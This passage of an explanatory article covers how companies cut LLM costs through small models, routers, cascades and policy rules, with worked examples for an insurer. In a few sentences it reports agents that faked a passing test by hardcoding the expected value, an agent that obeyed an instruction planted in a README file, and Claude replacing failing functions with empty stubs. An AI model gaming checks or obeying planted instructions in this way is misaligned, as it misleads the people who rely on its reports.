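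"No loss in task success" is a strict standard, and a company might accept a few more failures for a much lower price. Sharma and Mehta propose measuring the cost per successful task, the total cost divided by the number of valid outputs that run without error. Suppose the small model succeeds on 90% of letters and the frontier model on 99%. The cost per success is then $0.0007 for the small model and $0.015 for the frontier model, so the small model looks much better on this measure.

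But this measure counts only the wasted call as the cost of a failure. The frontier model costs 1.44 cents more per letter and prevents nine failures per hundred letters, so it saves money if the average failure costs more than 16 cents. When the acceptance check catches a failure, retrying with the frontier model costs only about 1.5 cents. A failure that reaches the claim file will usually cost far more than 16 cents, even if the only cost is a handler's time.

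*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) gives a real example of this trade-off when a model runs a whole agent. In its clearest comparison, on 40 tasks, switching from a small model to a large one raised the success rate by 26.7 percentage points and the cost by 2.7 cents per task. Each additional success cost about 10 cents, which is cheap for any task that would otherwise go to a person.

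### Dividing the work

Some steps don't need a model of any size. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that turns shift logs, the records a work crew keeps for the next crew, into structured summaries. The first version gave the model the whole log and asked for the whole summary in a single prompt. Every output was valid JSON, a standard data format, but none had content in every required section. An incoming crew could have seen no pending tasks in a summary because the model had left them out.

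The engineers then listed every field of the summary in a spreadsheet and checked whether its value already existed in the log. Over half of the values did. Timestamps, entry numbers and the severity levels chosen by operators each have one correct value, so a model that generates them can only copy them or get them wrong. Other fields needed interpretation, such as whether a problem was still active at the end of the shift.

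The rebuilt system makes four passes. First, code copies all the known values into the summary. A model then answers specific questions about each log entry, such as which section it belongs in. Next, code merges those answers with the copied values. If the model has returned a different value, such as a different severity level, the code keeps the original and records the discrepancy. In the last pass, a model links each conclusion to the log entries that support it. Microsoft calls this pass the least validated.

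On 15 synthetic logs, the share of complete summaries rose from 0% to 47%. In all the logs that still failed, the operator had recorded no system conditions, and the software had left sections blank. The engineers made the software write an entry stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing, which raised the share to 73% and then 100%. So more than half of the improvement came from handling empty sections. These percentages measure only completeness, and a summary that misclassified every fault could still count as complete. Microsoft had not tested the system on real logs.

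The same exercise would take some work away from the insurer's models. The customer's name, the dates of cover and the policy limit are already in the database, so code should copy them from there once it has the policy number. The date and cause of the damage appear only in what the customer wrote, so extracting them requires a model.

Software engineer Nitish Mane's *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (2026) sorts the steps that need a model by whether someone can write an acceptance check before the step runs. If they can, the step is "labor" and goes to the cheapest model that passes the check. If they can't, it is "judgment" and goes to a frontier model. Many routers instead try to sort requests by difficulty.

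The rule saves money because most of an agent's cost comes from reading. At every step, an agent resends the model its instructions and the conversation so far, along with the latest tool results. Mane cites data from the company Vantage, in which input tokens account for about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session. Mane therefore has cheaper models read the long texts and gives the frontier model only short ones. To review a change to a program, for example, the frontier model reads the change and its specification, but not the long session that produced them. If it had to read everything the cheaper model read, most of the saving would disappear.

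Mane also tested models on a desktop machine. One with 27 billion parameters came close to a frontier model at making changes that Mane had already described in writing. It ran on hardware Mane owned, but it would exceed the 10-billion-parameter guideline for small models.

The models did badly when left to check their own work. Mane deliberately set a task whose honest result was a failing test. In 10 of 13 configurations, the agent faked a pass by writing the expected value directly into the program. In another test, Mane planted a harmless instruction in a project's README file, and the agent obeyed it 16 times out of 20.

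These are one engineer's results, and all 13 configurations used models from a single family. Mane gives no frontier model's score on either test, so the results can't show whether large models behave better. They do show a gap in the rule, because wrong work could easily pass the first test's check even though the check was easy to write in advance. The insurer's check that the claimed amount appears in the letter has a similar weakness. If a customer asks for $1,800 and mentions a rejected quote of $2,300, the check will accept either figure.

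Mane warns that judgement can look like labour. An instruction such as "update the config to match" seems mechanical, but someone may have to decide which of two values was intended. For the insurer, recording the date of the damage is usually labour. But if a customer noticed damp in January and the pipe burst in March, choosing the date means deciding what happened, which may determine whether the policy covers the damage.

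A reasonable division for the insurer might look like this:

| Step | Done by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up dates of cover and policy limit | Code | The database already holds the values |
| Extract date, cause and amount from an ordinary letter | Small model | Past claims supply examples and a way to test the answers |
| Sort letters by type of damage | Small model | Handlers have already sorted thousands of them |
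| Choose between two possible dates of damage | Frontier model or a person | Nobody can write the check beforehand |
| Assess a disputed refusal with a surveyor's report | Frontier model, then a person | The number of steps is unpredictable and a mistake is expensive |

### What AT&T has moved

Large companies have begun to shift work away from the most expensive models. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, accounted for 20% of AI use at the telecoms company AT&T by May 2026, according to *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*, a New York Times report from September (Tan, 2026). The share had since risen to 40% and might reach 60% in the following months. Andy Markus, AT&T's chief data and AI officer, told Tan that the company was saving up to 80% on AI costs compared with earlier in the year.

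Other reports give different figures for AT&T's savings. *The Tokenomics Equation* (Markus, 2026) put the reduction at "as much as 90%", while PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) reported up to 56% for coding and some other tasks. All three figures are upper limits, and they probably cover different work. The change to open models cannot explain an 80% saving by itself. If all of AT&T's use had cost the same, moving 40% of it to free models would have saved 40%. AT&T also uses a router, and some of the saving must come from that.

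AT&T decides which applications to move to open models partly by their age. It has about 150 AI applications in use, according to Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy*, and it reviews those that have run on a closed model for more than a year. It estimates that open models are six to ten months behind the frontier, so by then an open model should be able to do what the closed one did when the application started. This approach is sensible because small and open models keep catching up with older frontier models, and it works for tasks that stay the same, as most claim letters do.

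However, open models aren't always small. Powell's *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live* explains that AT&T's own telecoms model is a further-trained version of Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. It is specialised, but three times the largest size that Belcak and his colleagues would call small. Tan reports that open models made up 58% of AI use in August 2026 among American users of OpenRouter, a platform that offers many models, up from 10% a year earlier. Some of the popular open models are very large, so the figure reflects price and licensing more than size.

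AT&T also still uses frontier models, and it intends to keep its staff's spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models at about the present level, according to The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*. Its experience may also be a poor guide for smaller companies. AT&T processes an average of 45 billion tokens a day, 4,500 times as many as the insurer, so the cost of the engineer, which would absorb more than half of the insurer's saving, would be negligible for AT&T.

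### What "replace" can mean

When a company reports that a small model has replaced a large one, it usually means that the two scored about the same on some test. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) shows that one model can match another's score without replacing it in other senses. The paper reviews 186 papers, mostly about the opposite substitution, in which general language models take over from architectures designed for one kind of data, such as graphs or time series. It distinguishes eight senses of "replace", several of which are useful for small models too.

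Functional replacement means comparable accuracy, and practical replacement means comparable cost, speed and calibration in use. Robustness means staying accurate on inputs unlike the training data, and universality means working on many kinds of task without a redesign. The insurer's small model could match the frontier model's accuracy on ordinary letters at a fraction of the cost, but fail in the week after a hailstorm, when thousands of customers describe a kind of damage that was rare in its training data. It would probably be no use for summarising a court ruling.

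Matching scores can also hide which component produces the results. Rezaee describes an experiment on three forecasting systems built around language models, which had been credited with work that other parts were doing. Researchers removed or replaced the language model in each system, and the much smaller systems that remained forecast better than the originals in most comparisons across 13 datasets.

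Something similar could happen at the insurer. Its small model might seem as good as the frontier model because code looks up half of the facts and the router sends difficult letters elsewhere. If the insurer then cancelled its contract for the frontier model, the small model would have to handle those letters for the first time. A fair test would give both models the same help from code and the same random sample of letters, including those the router normally sends elsewhere.

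Rezaee treats "orchestration", in which a language model directs specialised components, as a separate claim from replacement, because the components still do the specialised work. The distinction applies when a frontier model delegates to small models, which may process most of the tokens while the system still depends on the frontier model's plan.

### Long, open-ended work

Even people who favour small models expect large ones to keep some of the work. Sharma and Mehta list tasks that combine distant pieces of information from open sources, questions that need broad knowledge a search can't supply, safety-critical judgements in unfamiliar conditions, and complex repairs across large codebases. *AgenticQwen* (2026), which presents small models trained for tool use, reports strong results on many agent tasks but says that very open-ended work and long texts remain difficult. Deep searches,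 for instance, need more text than its 8- and 30-billion-parameter models can take in at once.

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, shows what a frontier model can do on a very long job. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun, works for Anthropic and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the job.

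Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns of one language into the other, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude then worked in parallel. For each piece of code, one copy made the change, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it. When the first full translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the system divided them among the copies.

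The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks on some platforms. It still introduced 19 known faults that those tests had missed, which the team has since fixed.

The port fits awkwardly with Mane's rule. Bun's tests existed before the work began and didn't depend on the programming language, so much of the translation was labour and should have gone to the cheapest model that could pass them. Sumner doesn't report trying a cheaper one. A small model might have fixed many of the 16,000 compiler errors, because the fixes were easy to check. It seems much less likely that one could have worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory across the whole program, or reorganised the code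 into about a hundred parts with no circular dependencies.

The frontier model did not always do the work honestly either. When Sumner asked for all the parts to compile, Claude began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, similar to what Mane's local models did with the failing test. Sumner stopped this within a few hours by changing the reviewers' instructions to reject such workarounds.

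Cheaper models could have saved at most $165,000 on a job that would otherwise have taken three engineers a year. A few months of repairs to a weaker model's work would have cancelled that saving. The insurer handles 10,000 letters a day and has few jobs like this, but replacing its old claims software would be one.

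## How a router chooses between cheap and expensive models

The insurer's small model handles ordinary letters well, and its frontier model does better on difficult ones. A router has to guess which kind each letter is before either model answers it. The only way to be certain would be to have both models answer every letter and compare the results, which would cost more than using the frontier model for everything.

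### Cost and the quality floor

Elbakoury and colleagues, whose hypothetical prices the insurer's example uses, treat routing as an optimisation problem. A policy π assigns each letter *x* to a model. Each assignment has a cost *c* and an expected quality *q* between 0 and 1, such as the chance that all the extracted facts are right. The best policy has the lowest average cost that still keeps average quality above a floor:

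minimise E[*c*(π(*x*), *x*)] subject to E[*q*(π(*x*), *x*)] ≥ *Q*,

where E is the average over all letters and *Q* is the floor the insurer has chosen.

The solution puts a price on quality. Suppose one more correct record is worth λ dollars to the insurer. If the small model has cost *c*₁ and quality *q*₁ on a letter, and the frontier model has *c*₂ and *q*₂, the letter should go to the frontier model when

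λ(*q*₂ − *q*₁) > *c*₂ − *c*₁.

The right-hand side is 1.44 cents. If λ is $1, the frontier model is worth its price on any letter where it raises the chance of a correct record by more than 1.44 percentage points. The insurer can base λ on what its mistakes cost, or adjust λ until average quality just meets the floor.

Many routers use a simpler rule and pick the cheapest model whose predicted quality meets a fixed threshold. This can waste money. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of request. A stronger model would raise quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on the first type and from 0.81 to 1.00 on the second. With the threshold at 0.80, the router uses the stronger model for the first type, where it adds almost nothing, and the cheaper model for the second, where the stronger one would help much more.

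An average can also hide poor results for a particular group of requests. If the small model gets 99% of the insurer's letters right, it meets a floor of 99% even if the 100 letters it gets wrong each day are all the letters it receives in Portuguese. Elbakoury and colleagues suggest a separate floor for each group of requests that matters. The insurer would then have to decide which groups those are and measure quality in each. It would probably also save less, because separate floors rule out some of the cheapest policies.

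An accuracy floor defined relative to the frontier model can allow many more errors than its wording suggests. If the frontier model is right 99% of the time, a floor of "95% of the frontier model's accuracy" permits accuracy as low as 94.05%, and the insurer's wrong records could rise from 100 a day to 595.

### What routing can save

Let φ be the share of letters that the router sends to the frontier model. The average cost of a letter is then φ*c*₂ + (1 − φ)*c*₁. Sending everything to the frontier model costs *c*₂ per letter, so routing cuts the bill by a factor of

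*R* = *c*₂ / (φ*c*₂ + (1 − φ)*c*₁).

Dividing the top and bottom by *c*₁, and writing ρ for the price ratio *c*₂/*c*₁, gives

*R* = ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ).

For the insurer, ρ is 25. If 5% of letters go to the frontier model, those 500 letters cost $7.50 a day and the other 9,500 cost $5.70. The total is $13.20 instead of $150, so *R* is about 11.

| Share sent to the frontier model | Daily bill | *R* |
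|---|---|---|
| 0% | $6.00 | 25 |
| 2% | $8.88 | 16.9 |
| 5% | $13.20 | 11.4 |
| 10% | $20.40 | 7.4 |
| 25% | $42.00 | 3.6 |
| 50% | $78.00 | 1.9 |

*R* can never exceed the price ratio, so anyone who claims a 50-fold saving from two models whose prices differ 25-fold has made a mistake or is counting something else. *R* also falls quickly as φ rises. When φ is 5%, the frontier model accounts for more than half the bill, so halving the price of the small model would save the insurer only $2.85 a day.

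The formula assumes that all letters cost the same to process on a given model. Difficult letters are often longer. If the letters sent to the frontier model use τ times as many tokens as the others, the formula becomes

*R* = (1 − φ + φτ) / ((1 − φ)/ρ + φτ).

If the 500 difficult letters were ten times as long as the rest, they would cost $75 a day and the routed bill would rise to $80.70. Sending everything to the frontier model would cost $217.50, so *R* would drop from 11.4 to about 2.7. But the insurer would still save $136.80 a day, as before, because it would pay frontier prices for the long letters either way. A company comparing routers should therefore compare dollar savings as well as *R*.

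Running the router also costs money. Elbakoury and colleagues price a short classification call to a small model, with 150 input tokens and 30 output tokens, at $0.000066. That adds 66 cents to the insurer's daily bill and lowers *R* from 11.4 to 10.8. These sums don't show that 5% is achievable. That depends on how well the router can identify the letters that need the frontier model.

### Predicting before any model answers

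A router has to predict from the request which model will succeed. Length is a poor signal. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that "Is this contract valid?" is only four words but may need legal expertise, while pulling every email address out of a long document is easy. Better signals include the kind of task, how much material the model has to combine, and how many constraints the answer must satisfy.

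A programmer can turn such signals into fixed rules, such as sending every letter with more than two attachments to the frontier model. Fixed rules take little compute and anyone can read them, but they miss any difficulty the programmer didn't think of. Most published routers learn from results instead.

One approach trains a predictor of difficulty. For the insurer it would work like this:

1. The insurer takes a representative sample of past letters and has both models answer each one, preferably several times.
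2. It scores the answers against facts that claims handlers have confirmed.
3. It trains a small classifier to estimate, from the letter alone, the chance that the small model's answer will be good enough.
4. On letters the classifier hasn't seen, it looks for the threshold that meets the quality floor at the lowest cost.
5. The router then sends a new letter to the small model if the estimate is above the threshold, and to the frontier model otherwise.

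The repeated answers in the first step matter because models sometimes succeed by luck. Suppose the small model gets a certain kind of letter right 60% of the time and a better model 90%, and the insurer wants at least 85%. If each model answers only once and ties go to the cheaper one, the small model gets the label "adequate" in 60% of cases. The classifier would then learn to send it these letters even though it falls short of 85%.

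Hybrid LLM, which Dujian Ding and colleagues published in 2024, is the standard example of this approach. Its classifier estimates whether a small model's answer will match a large one's. Elbakoury and colleagues report that sending 40% of requests to the small model caused no measurable loss of quality when the two models came from the same family and had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The loss was 2.9% when the pair was a 13-billion-parameter model and GPT-3.5, and 10.3% when the models had 800 million and 13 billion parameters. The more the models differ in ability, the fewer requests a router can safely send to the weaker one. This is a problem for the insurer, because models that differ greatly in price usually differ greatly in ability too.

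Instead of training a classifier, the insurer could ask a cheap language model to grade each letter as easy, medium or hard. It could set this up in an afternoon, but it wouldn't know how often the grades were right until it had collected the same test data that a trained classifier needs.

A router can use clustering to choose a model based on similar past requests, without making a separate prediction for each new one. Software turns every past request into an embedding, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It sorts the requests into a fixed number of groups by assigning each one to the nearest group centre, moving each centre to the average of its members, and repeating until the groups stop changing. For each group, it records how accurate each model was and what it cost. When a new request arrives, the router finds the most similar group and picks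 the model with the best record for that group. A single setting determines how much accuracy counts against cost.

Avengers-Pro, a router of this type with 64 groups, needs no neural-network training of its own. To add a model, the insurer would run it on the stored letters and add its results to each group's record. The weakness is that similar texts can differ a lot in difficulty. A simple burst-pipe claim and one with a disputed cause may well be put in the same group.

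Similarity is an even riskier guide in semantic caching, where software reuses the answer to a similar earlier request instead of choosing a model to write a new one. In a test by Elbakoury and colleagues, a cache that required a similarity of at least 0.98 found 22 matches. All 22 stored answers were wrong for the new request because some underlying value had changed. Two claim letters that differ only in the amount would cause the same error.

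Other routers learn from human preferences. People compare two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the router learns to predict how likely people are to prefer the stronger model's answer. If this probability is above a threshold, the request goes to the stronger model. RouteLLM, which Isaac Ong and colleagues released in 2024, was trained on such comparisons and routed requests between GPT-4 and the much cheaper Mixtral.

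RouteLLM's savings varied widely by task. According to Elbakoury and colleagues, it cut costs by a factor of 3.66 on a conversation test while keeping about 95% of GPT-4's score, and by a factor of 1.49 on school mathematics while keeping about 87%. The router worked on new pairs of models without retraining, though less well when their strengths and weaknesses differed from those of the original pair.

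Preferences would suit the insurer's acknowledgement letters, since a reader can judge whether a letter is clear and polite. They would be a poor guide for extracting facts, because a neat record with the wrong date looks as good as a correct one unless the reader checks it against the customer's letter.

### Trying the cheap model first

A cascade avoids some of the guesswork because it evaluates a model's answer before deciding whether to try another model. FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou introduced in 2023, was the first well-known cascade for commercial language models. The cheapest model answers first, and a small trained scorer uses the request and the answer to estimate whether the answer is good. If the score clears a threshold, the answer goes to the user. Otherwise, the next model tries. An optimiser picks the order of the models and the threshold at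 each stage.

FrugalGPT reported cutting costs by up to 98% while matching the accuracy of the best single model. In one case study, it matched GPT-4 at a fifth of the cost. These results helped start the field, but they date from a time when GPT-4 was extremely expensive compared with the alternatives.

The insurer's cascade would send all 10,000 letters to the small model for $6 and then escalate 5% of them for $7.50. The total is $13.50 before the cost of checking, or 30 cents more than direct routing. The escalated letters also take longer, because the second call can't start until the first has finished and its answer has failed the check.

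A cascade can achieve higher quality than any router that sees only the requests. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of two models that are each right half the time, independently of each other. If nothing in the requests indicates which model will succeed, any way of dividing them between the models gives 50% correct answers. A cascade with a perfect checker keeps the first model's correct answers and passes the remaining requests to the second model, which gets half of them right, for a total of 75%. Perfect checkers don't exist for most tasks, so whether a cascade is worthwhile depends largely on the price and reliability of the available checkers.

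A cascade of two models costs less than sending every query to the stronger one if the share of the smaller model's answers it accepts is greater than *c*₁/*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs per query of the smaller and stronger models. For the insurer, this threshold is only 4%, plus an allowance for the cost of checking answers, so almost any useful small model meets it.

In a longer cascade, a company has to compare the cost of the whole path with and without each stage. In another example from Elbakoury and colleagues, three models cost 1, 2 and 100 units per call, and the first answers only 10% of requests acceptably. Removing the first model still raises the average cost from 12.8 units to 22, because the second model's checker would reject the requests the first can answer and pass them to the third. Comparing the first model's price with only the second's would miss this saving,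 since on that basis the first would have to save half of the calls to the second to pay for itself.

The requests that reach the stronger model are also harder than average. Elbakoury and colleagues tested a cascade on 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. GPT-6 Luna answered first, a second call to Luna rated its confidence in the answer, and doubtful cases went to the more expensive GPT-6.1 Sol. The cascade got 97.95% right, compared with 97.88% for Sol alone, which cost 2.19 times as much. Sol was right on only 94.12% of the problems passed to it. Using its average accuracy for those problems would have given a forecast of 98.92% for the cascade.

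This saves money at equal quality, though far less than the 11-fold figure in the insurer's example. The result comes from one pair of models on one dataset of problems with definite answers. The cost of confidence checks explains part of the gap, and leaving it out would have made the saving appear to be 2.70-fold.

Some systems mix these approaches. BEST-Route, from 2025, chooses a model before any answer is generated, decides how many answers to request from it, and keeps the best one. Several attempts by a cheap model can sometimes replace one by an expensive model. BEST-Route reports cost reductions of up to 60% with a quality loss of 0.8%, but that figure doesn't appear to include the cost of the model that picked the best answer.

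### Why a calibrated router can be useless

A router is calibrated if its estimates match what happens. When it gives the small model a 90% chance of handling a letter correctly, the small model should be right 90% of the time. A router can be calibrated and still not save any money.

Elbakoury and colleagues show this with a small model that is right 90% of the time and a frontier model that is right 99% of the time. Suppose every request looks the same to the router. It predicts 90% for each one, and its estimates are perfectly calibrated. However, it has no idea *which* 10% the small model will get wrong. If the company wants 98% of answers to be right, all the router can do is divide the requests at random, and the share φ that goes to the frontier model has to satisfy

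0.90(1 − φ) + 0.99φ = 0.98.

This gives φ = 88.9%, and *R* is only 1.12. The insurer's bill would fall from $150 to $134.

The router lacks discrimination, the ability to separate the requests that the small model will get right from those it won't. If a second router could identify the small model's failures exactly, and the frontier model could correct nine out of ten of them, sending 8.9% of letters to the frontier model would be enough for 98% accuracy. The bill would be about $19 a day. Both routers are calibrated and have the same models and accuracy target, so the difference of $115 a day comes entirely from discrimination.

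Any company can split its requests between cheap and expensive models at random, so a router is worth having only if it produces more correct answers than a random split at the same cost. When Elbakoury and colleagues trained a router on GSM8K problems and tested it on 2,500 new ones, 96.28% of the answers were correct, compared with 96.32% for a random split at the same cost.

A second test, with three small Qwen models, had a similar outcome. No learned router met the quality requirement, so the software used the largest model for everything and got 67.19% right. A cascade that checked answers against the source text reached 76.95% at 1.12 times the cost. In these tests, checking an answer was more useful than trying to predict its quality from the question.

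The first result may be partly due to the task. When both models solve nearly all the problems, there are few failures to predict, and those few may be close to random. The insurer's letters probably make failures easier to predict, since a surveyor's report or a second claimant is visible in the text.

A router's ability to tell easy letters from hard ones can also fade, for example when a supplier updates a model without changing its name or the insurer starts selling a new kind of policy. If the router then sends hard letters to the small model, complaints will eventually reveal the problem, but if it sends easy letters to the frontier model, the only sign is a higher bill. The insurer should therefore keep sending a random sample of letters to both models and comparing the results. People who write requests can also manipulate the signals a router relies on.

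### Routers against the best single model

For years, researchers tested their routers on different models and questions, which made the results hard to compare. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides about 400,000 answers from 33 models on 21 datasets, covering subjects including mathematics, programming, general knowledge and tool use. Because the answers and their costs are recorded, anyone can work out how a router would have scored without paying for the model calls again.

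The benchmark has two parts. One tests whether a router can combine the strengths of 20 models of roughly 7 billion parameters each. The other measures cost as well as accuracy, using 13 large models with very different prices. Li and colleagues trained each router on 70% of the questions and tested it on the other 30%, repeating this with five random splits. They compared the routers with the single model that had the best average, and with an ideal router that uses hindsight to pick the cheapest model that answered correctly.

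These results are for the large models. The costs are for the test questions only, and OpenRouter's figures cover nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 55.7% | $7 |
| GPT-5 alone (best single model) | 66.0% | $126 |
| OpenRouter (commercial) | 49.7% | $82 |
| Hybrid LLM | 57.6% | $19 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | $59 |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | $111 |
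| GraphRouter, set for accuracy | 67.8% | $150 |
| Avengers-Pro, set for accuracy | 68.6% | $124 |
| Perfect chooser | 85.7% | $23 |

Three routers, including the commercial one, were less accurate than GPT-5 alone. Hybrid LLM and FrugalGPT were much cheaper, though, and a company might accept that trade. Random routing at the same cost is a fairer comparison for them, because Li and colleagues had these two and RouteLLM choose only between Qwen3-235B and GPT-5. Sending a random 44% of the questions to GPT-5 would have cost as much as FrugalGPT's cascade and scored about 60.2%, slightly better than the cascade. Hybrid LLM beat random routing at its own cost by less than a percentage point. RouteLLM beat it by about three points, so it had some ability to identify which questions to send to GPT-5.

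OpenRouter's result is harder to interpret because users couldn't change its list of models, which included GPT-5 but also many older ones. Its low score may partly reflect a tendency to choose cheap models. *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, an article by 潘 on a Chinese financial news site, reported that by mid-2026 OpenRouter was choosing one of Google's cheapest models about a third of the time and GPT-5.5 only about 10% of the time. But price can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-235B alone was right more often than OpenRouter on the same nine datasets, at less than 4% of the cost.

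Avengers-Pro achieved the largest saving at GPT-5's level of accuracy, 31.7%. This is far less than the insurer's potential saving of 91%, probably mainly because the questions were hard. Li and colleagues excluded datasets that the large models had already mastered, so there were few easy questions for a cheap model to answer. Even GPT-5 got a third of the remaining questions wrong. Most claim letters are easy, so the insurer can reasonably hope for a larger saving, but it can't infer one from these results.

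The perfect chooser's score suggests that routers have a lot of room to improve. A chooser that used the best model for each dataset would have scored 69.2%, barely more than Avengers-Pro, so today's routers seem to do little more than recognise a question's subject. They do badly when only a few models can answer a question correctly. When choosing among the 20 small models, the clustering router was right on about a quarter of the questions that at most three of them could answer.

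Some of that room for improvement is out of reach for any real router, because the perfect chooser gets credit for lucky guesses that no real router could predict. If 13 models guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 98% of the time, and the perfect chooser would be scored as correct each time.

Replacing the router's embedding model with a much weaker one made little difference. Adding models to the pool helped less and less, and a few well-chosen models did better than a larger random selection. The insurer probably doesn't need more than two or three models.

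A second large comparison, *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), was more favourable to routers. It tested more than 16 routers on text, images, video and other material, and reported that learned routers did 14.6% better than the strongest fixed model. This figure matches its results on general text tasks, where the best router, RouterDC, scored 80.56 and the largest model scored 70.29.

The two comparisons disagree mainly because they use different baselines. Feng and colleagues compared the routers with always using the smallest model and always using the largest, but not with the best single model. Their pool contained 18 models with downloadable weights and no proprietary frontier model, and the largest was mediocre at many tasks, so a router could beat it fairly easily. Li and colleagues' pool contained GPT-5, which had the best average by more than five points, so a router had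 much less to gain by choosing another model.

Feng and colleagues' results include something close to the missing baseline. EloRouter ignores the request and always picks the model with the highest overall rating. It averaged 44.7 across the text, memory, image, video and time-series tests, compared with 45.5 for the best learned router and 38.7 for always using the largest model. Most of the improvement over the largest model therefore came from finding a better model, and very little from choosing a model for each request. The exception was the general text tasks, where EloRouter scored only 64.2.

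They also ran a small trial in Slack with 15 people, who compared pairs of answers. The researchers checked how often each router would have picked the answer the user preferred. The best router, which took account of who was asking, did so 83.1% of the time, and EloRouter did so 82.2% of the time. That difference could easily be chance in such a small trial.

A router that ranks first in one evaluation can do poorly in another. RouterDC had the best score on Feng and colleagues' general text tasks, but it fell to tenth out of 11 when they gave cost the greatest weight. In Li and colleagues' test of small models, RouterDC scored nearly seven points below the best single model.

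It makes sense for the insurer to find the best single model for its letters first, and then test whether a router beats it. Because most of the letters are easy and the models' prices differ 25-fold, even a fairly crude router may beat the single model on cost. The router also needs to beat choosing between the models by coin flip, or the insurer is paying for software that works no better than chance.

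### ChatGPT's router

ChatGPT provided the largest public trial of routing. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models, and a router sent each request either to a fast one or to a slower one that reasoned before answering. OpenAI meant the router to replace a long menu of models, which chief executive Sam Altman called a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*).

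Many users disliked losing the choice of model, and some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them about which one they were getting. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose laboratory studies routing and who worked on *LLMRouter*, told Goldman that the system might be sending parts of one request to different models and producing small contradictions, but could not confirm this. OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the routing, and it brought back the older GPT-4o for Pro users. It also added a manual choice between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", as The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes.

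In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the release note of 11 December, which announced that these users would no longer be switched to reasoning automatically. They would get the fast model unless they chose otherwise, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

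OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, gives two further reasons for the rollback. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Routing was also expensive. Soon after the launch, Altman said that the share of free users using reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

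How much a router saves depends on what it replaces. The formula for *R* compares routing with sending everything to the expensive model, but OpenAI's free users had been sending almost everything to the cheap one. If the rise in reasoning use from 1% to 7% also applied to requests, and a reasoning answer cost 25 times as much as a quick one, the average cost of a request would more than double. The router may have improved the answers, but it could hardly have saved money on people who had rarely used the expensive model.

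Automatic switching lasted longer for paying customers, although OpenAI moved it into a settings menu in March 2026, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). In August, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for choosing how much thought goes into an answer. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that one model now produced both quick and more considered answers for these subscribers, so that extra thinking would no longer feel like a switch to a different model. ChatGPT could still automatically move a difficult question from the quickest setting to the next one, according to iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT gets a GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning slider as Luna expands free chats*.

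In October 2026 OpenAI moved paying users' chats to GPT-6 Sol, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI's help pages state that the "Instant" setting on the Plus and Pro plans no longer switches to more thinking for complex requests, even if the user asks ChatGPT to "think harder". Free and Go users have a "Think" button, which gives the smaller Luna model more time but doesn't call Sol. Managed workspaces for businesses and universities have separate arrangements.

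On personal plans, the user's subscription and settings now determine most of the model choices that the router made in 2025. ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety, whatever level of thinking the user has chosen.

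## Rules that override the router

A router weighs price against expected quality, but some letters shouldn't go to a particular model at any price. The policy layer therefore acts first. It removes every model that the insurer's rules forbid for a letter and leaves the router to choose among the rest. If *A*(*x*) is the set of models the rules allow for letter *x*, the router picks the model *i* in *A*(*x*) with the lowest value of

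*c*ᵢ(*x*) − λ*q*ᵢ(*x*),

which is its cost minus the dollar value of its expected quality. When the rules allow only one model, the router has nothing to decide. When they allow none, the letter goes to a person.

### What the rules cover

The insurer's first rule is that the router may use only models on an approved list. Someone tests each model on the insurer's own letters and reads the supplier's contract before adding it. Approval covers only the exact version tested, so a new release gets no letters until it has passed the same tests. Fallback models must be on the list too, because otherwise the router could respond to an outage by sending customers' letters to a model that nobody at the insurer has examined.

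Other rules depend on the data in the letter. Suppose the insurer must keep letters with medical records on its own machines, where only the small model runs, but requires the frontier model for letters about injuries. If a letter about an injury has a hospital report attached, no model satisfies both rules, so the letter has to go to a claims handler unless software can remove the medical details first.

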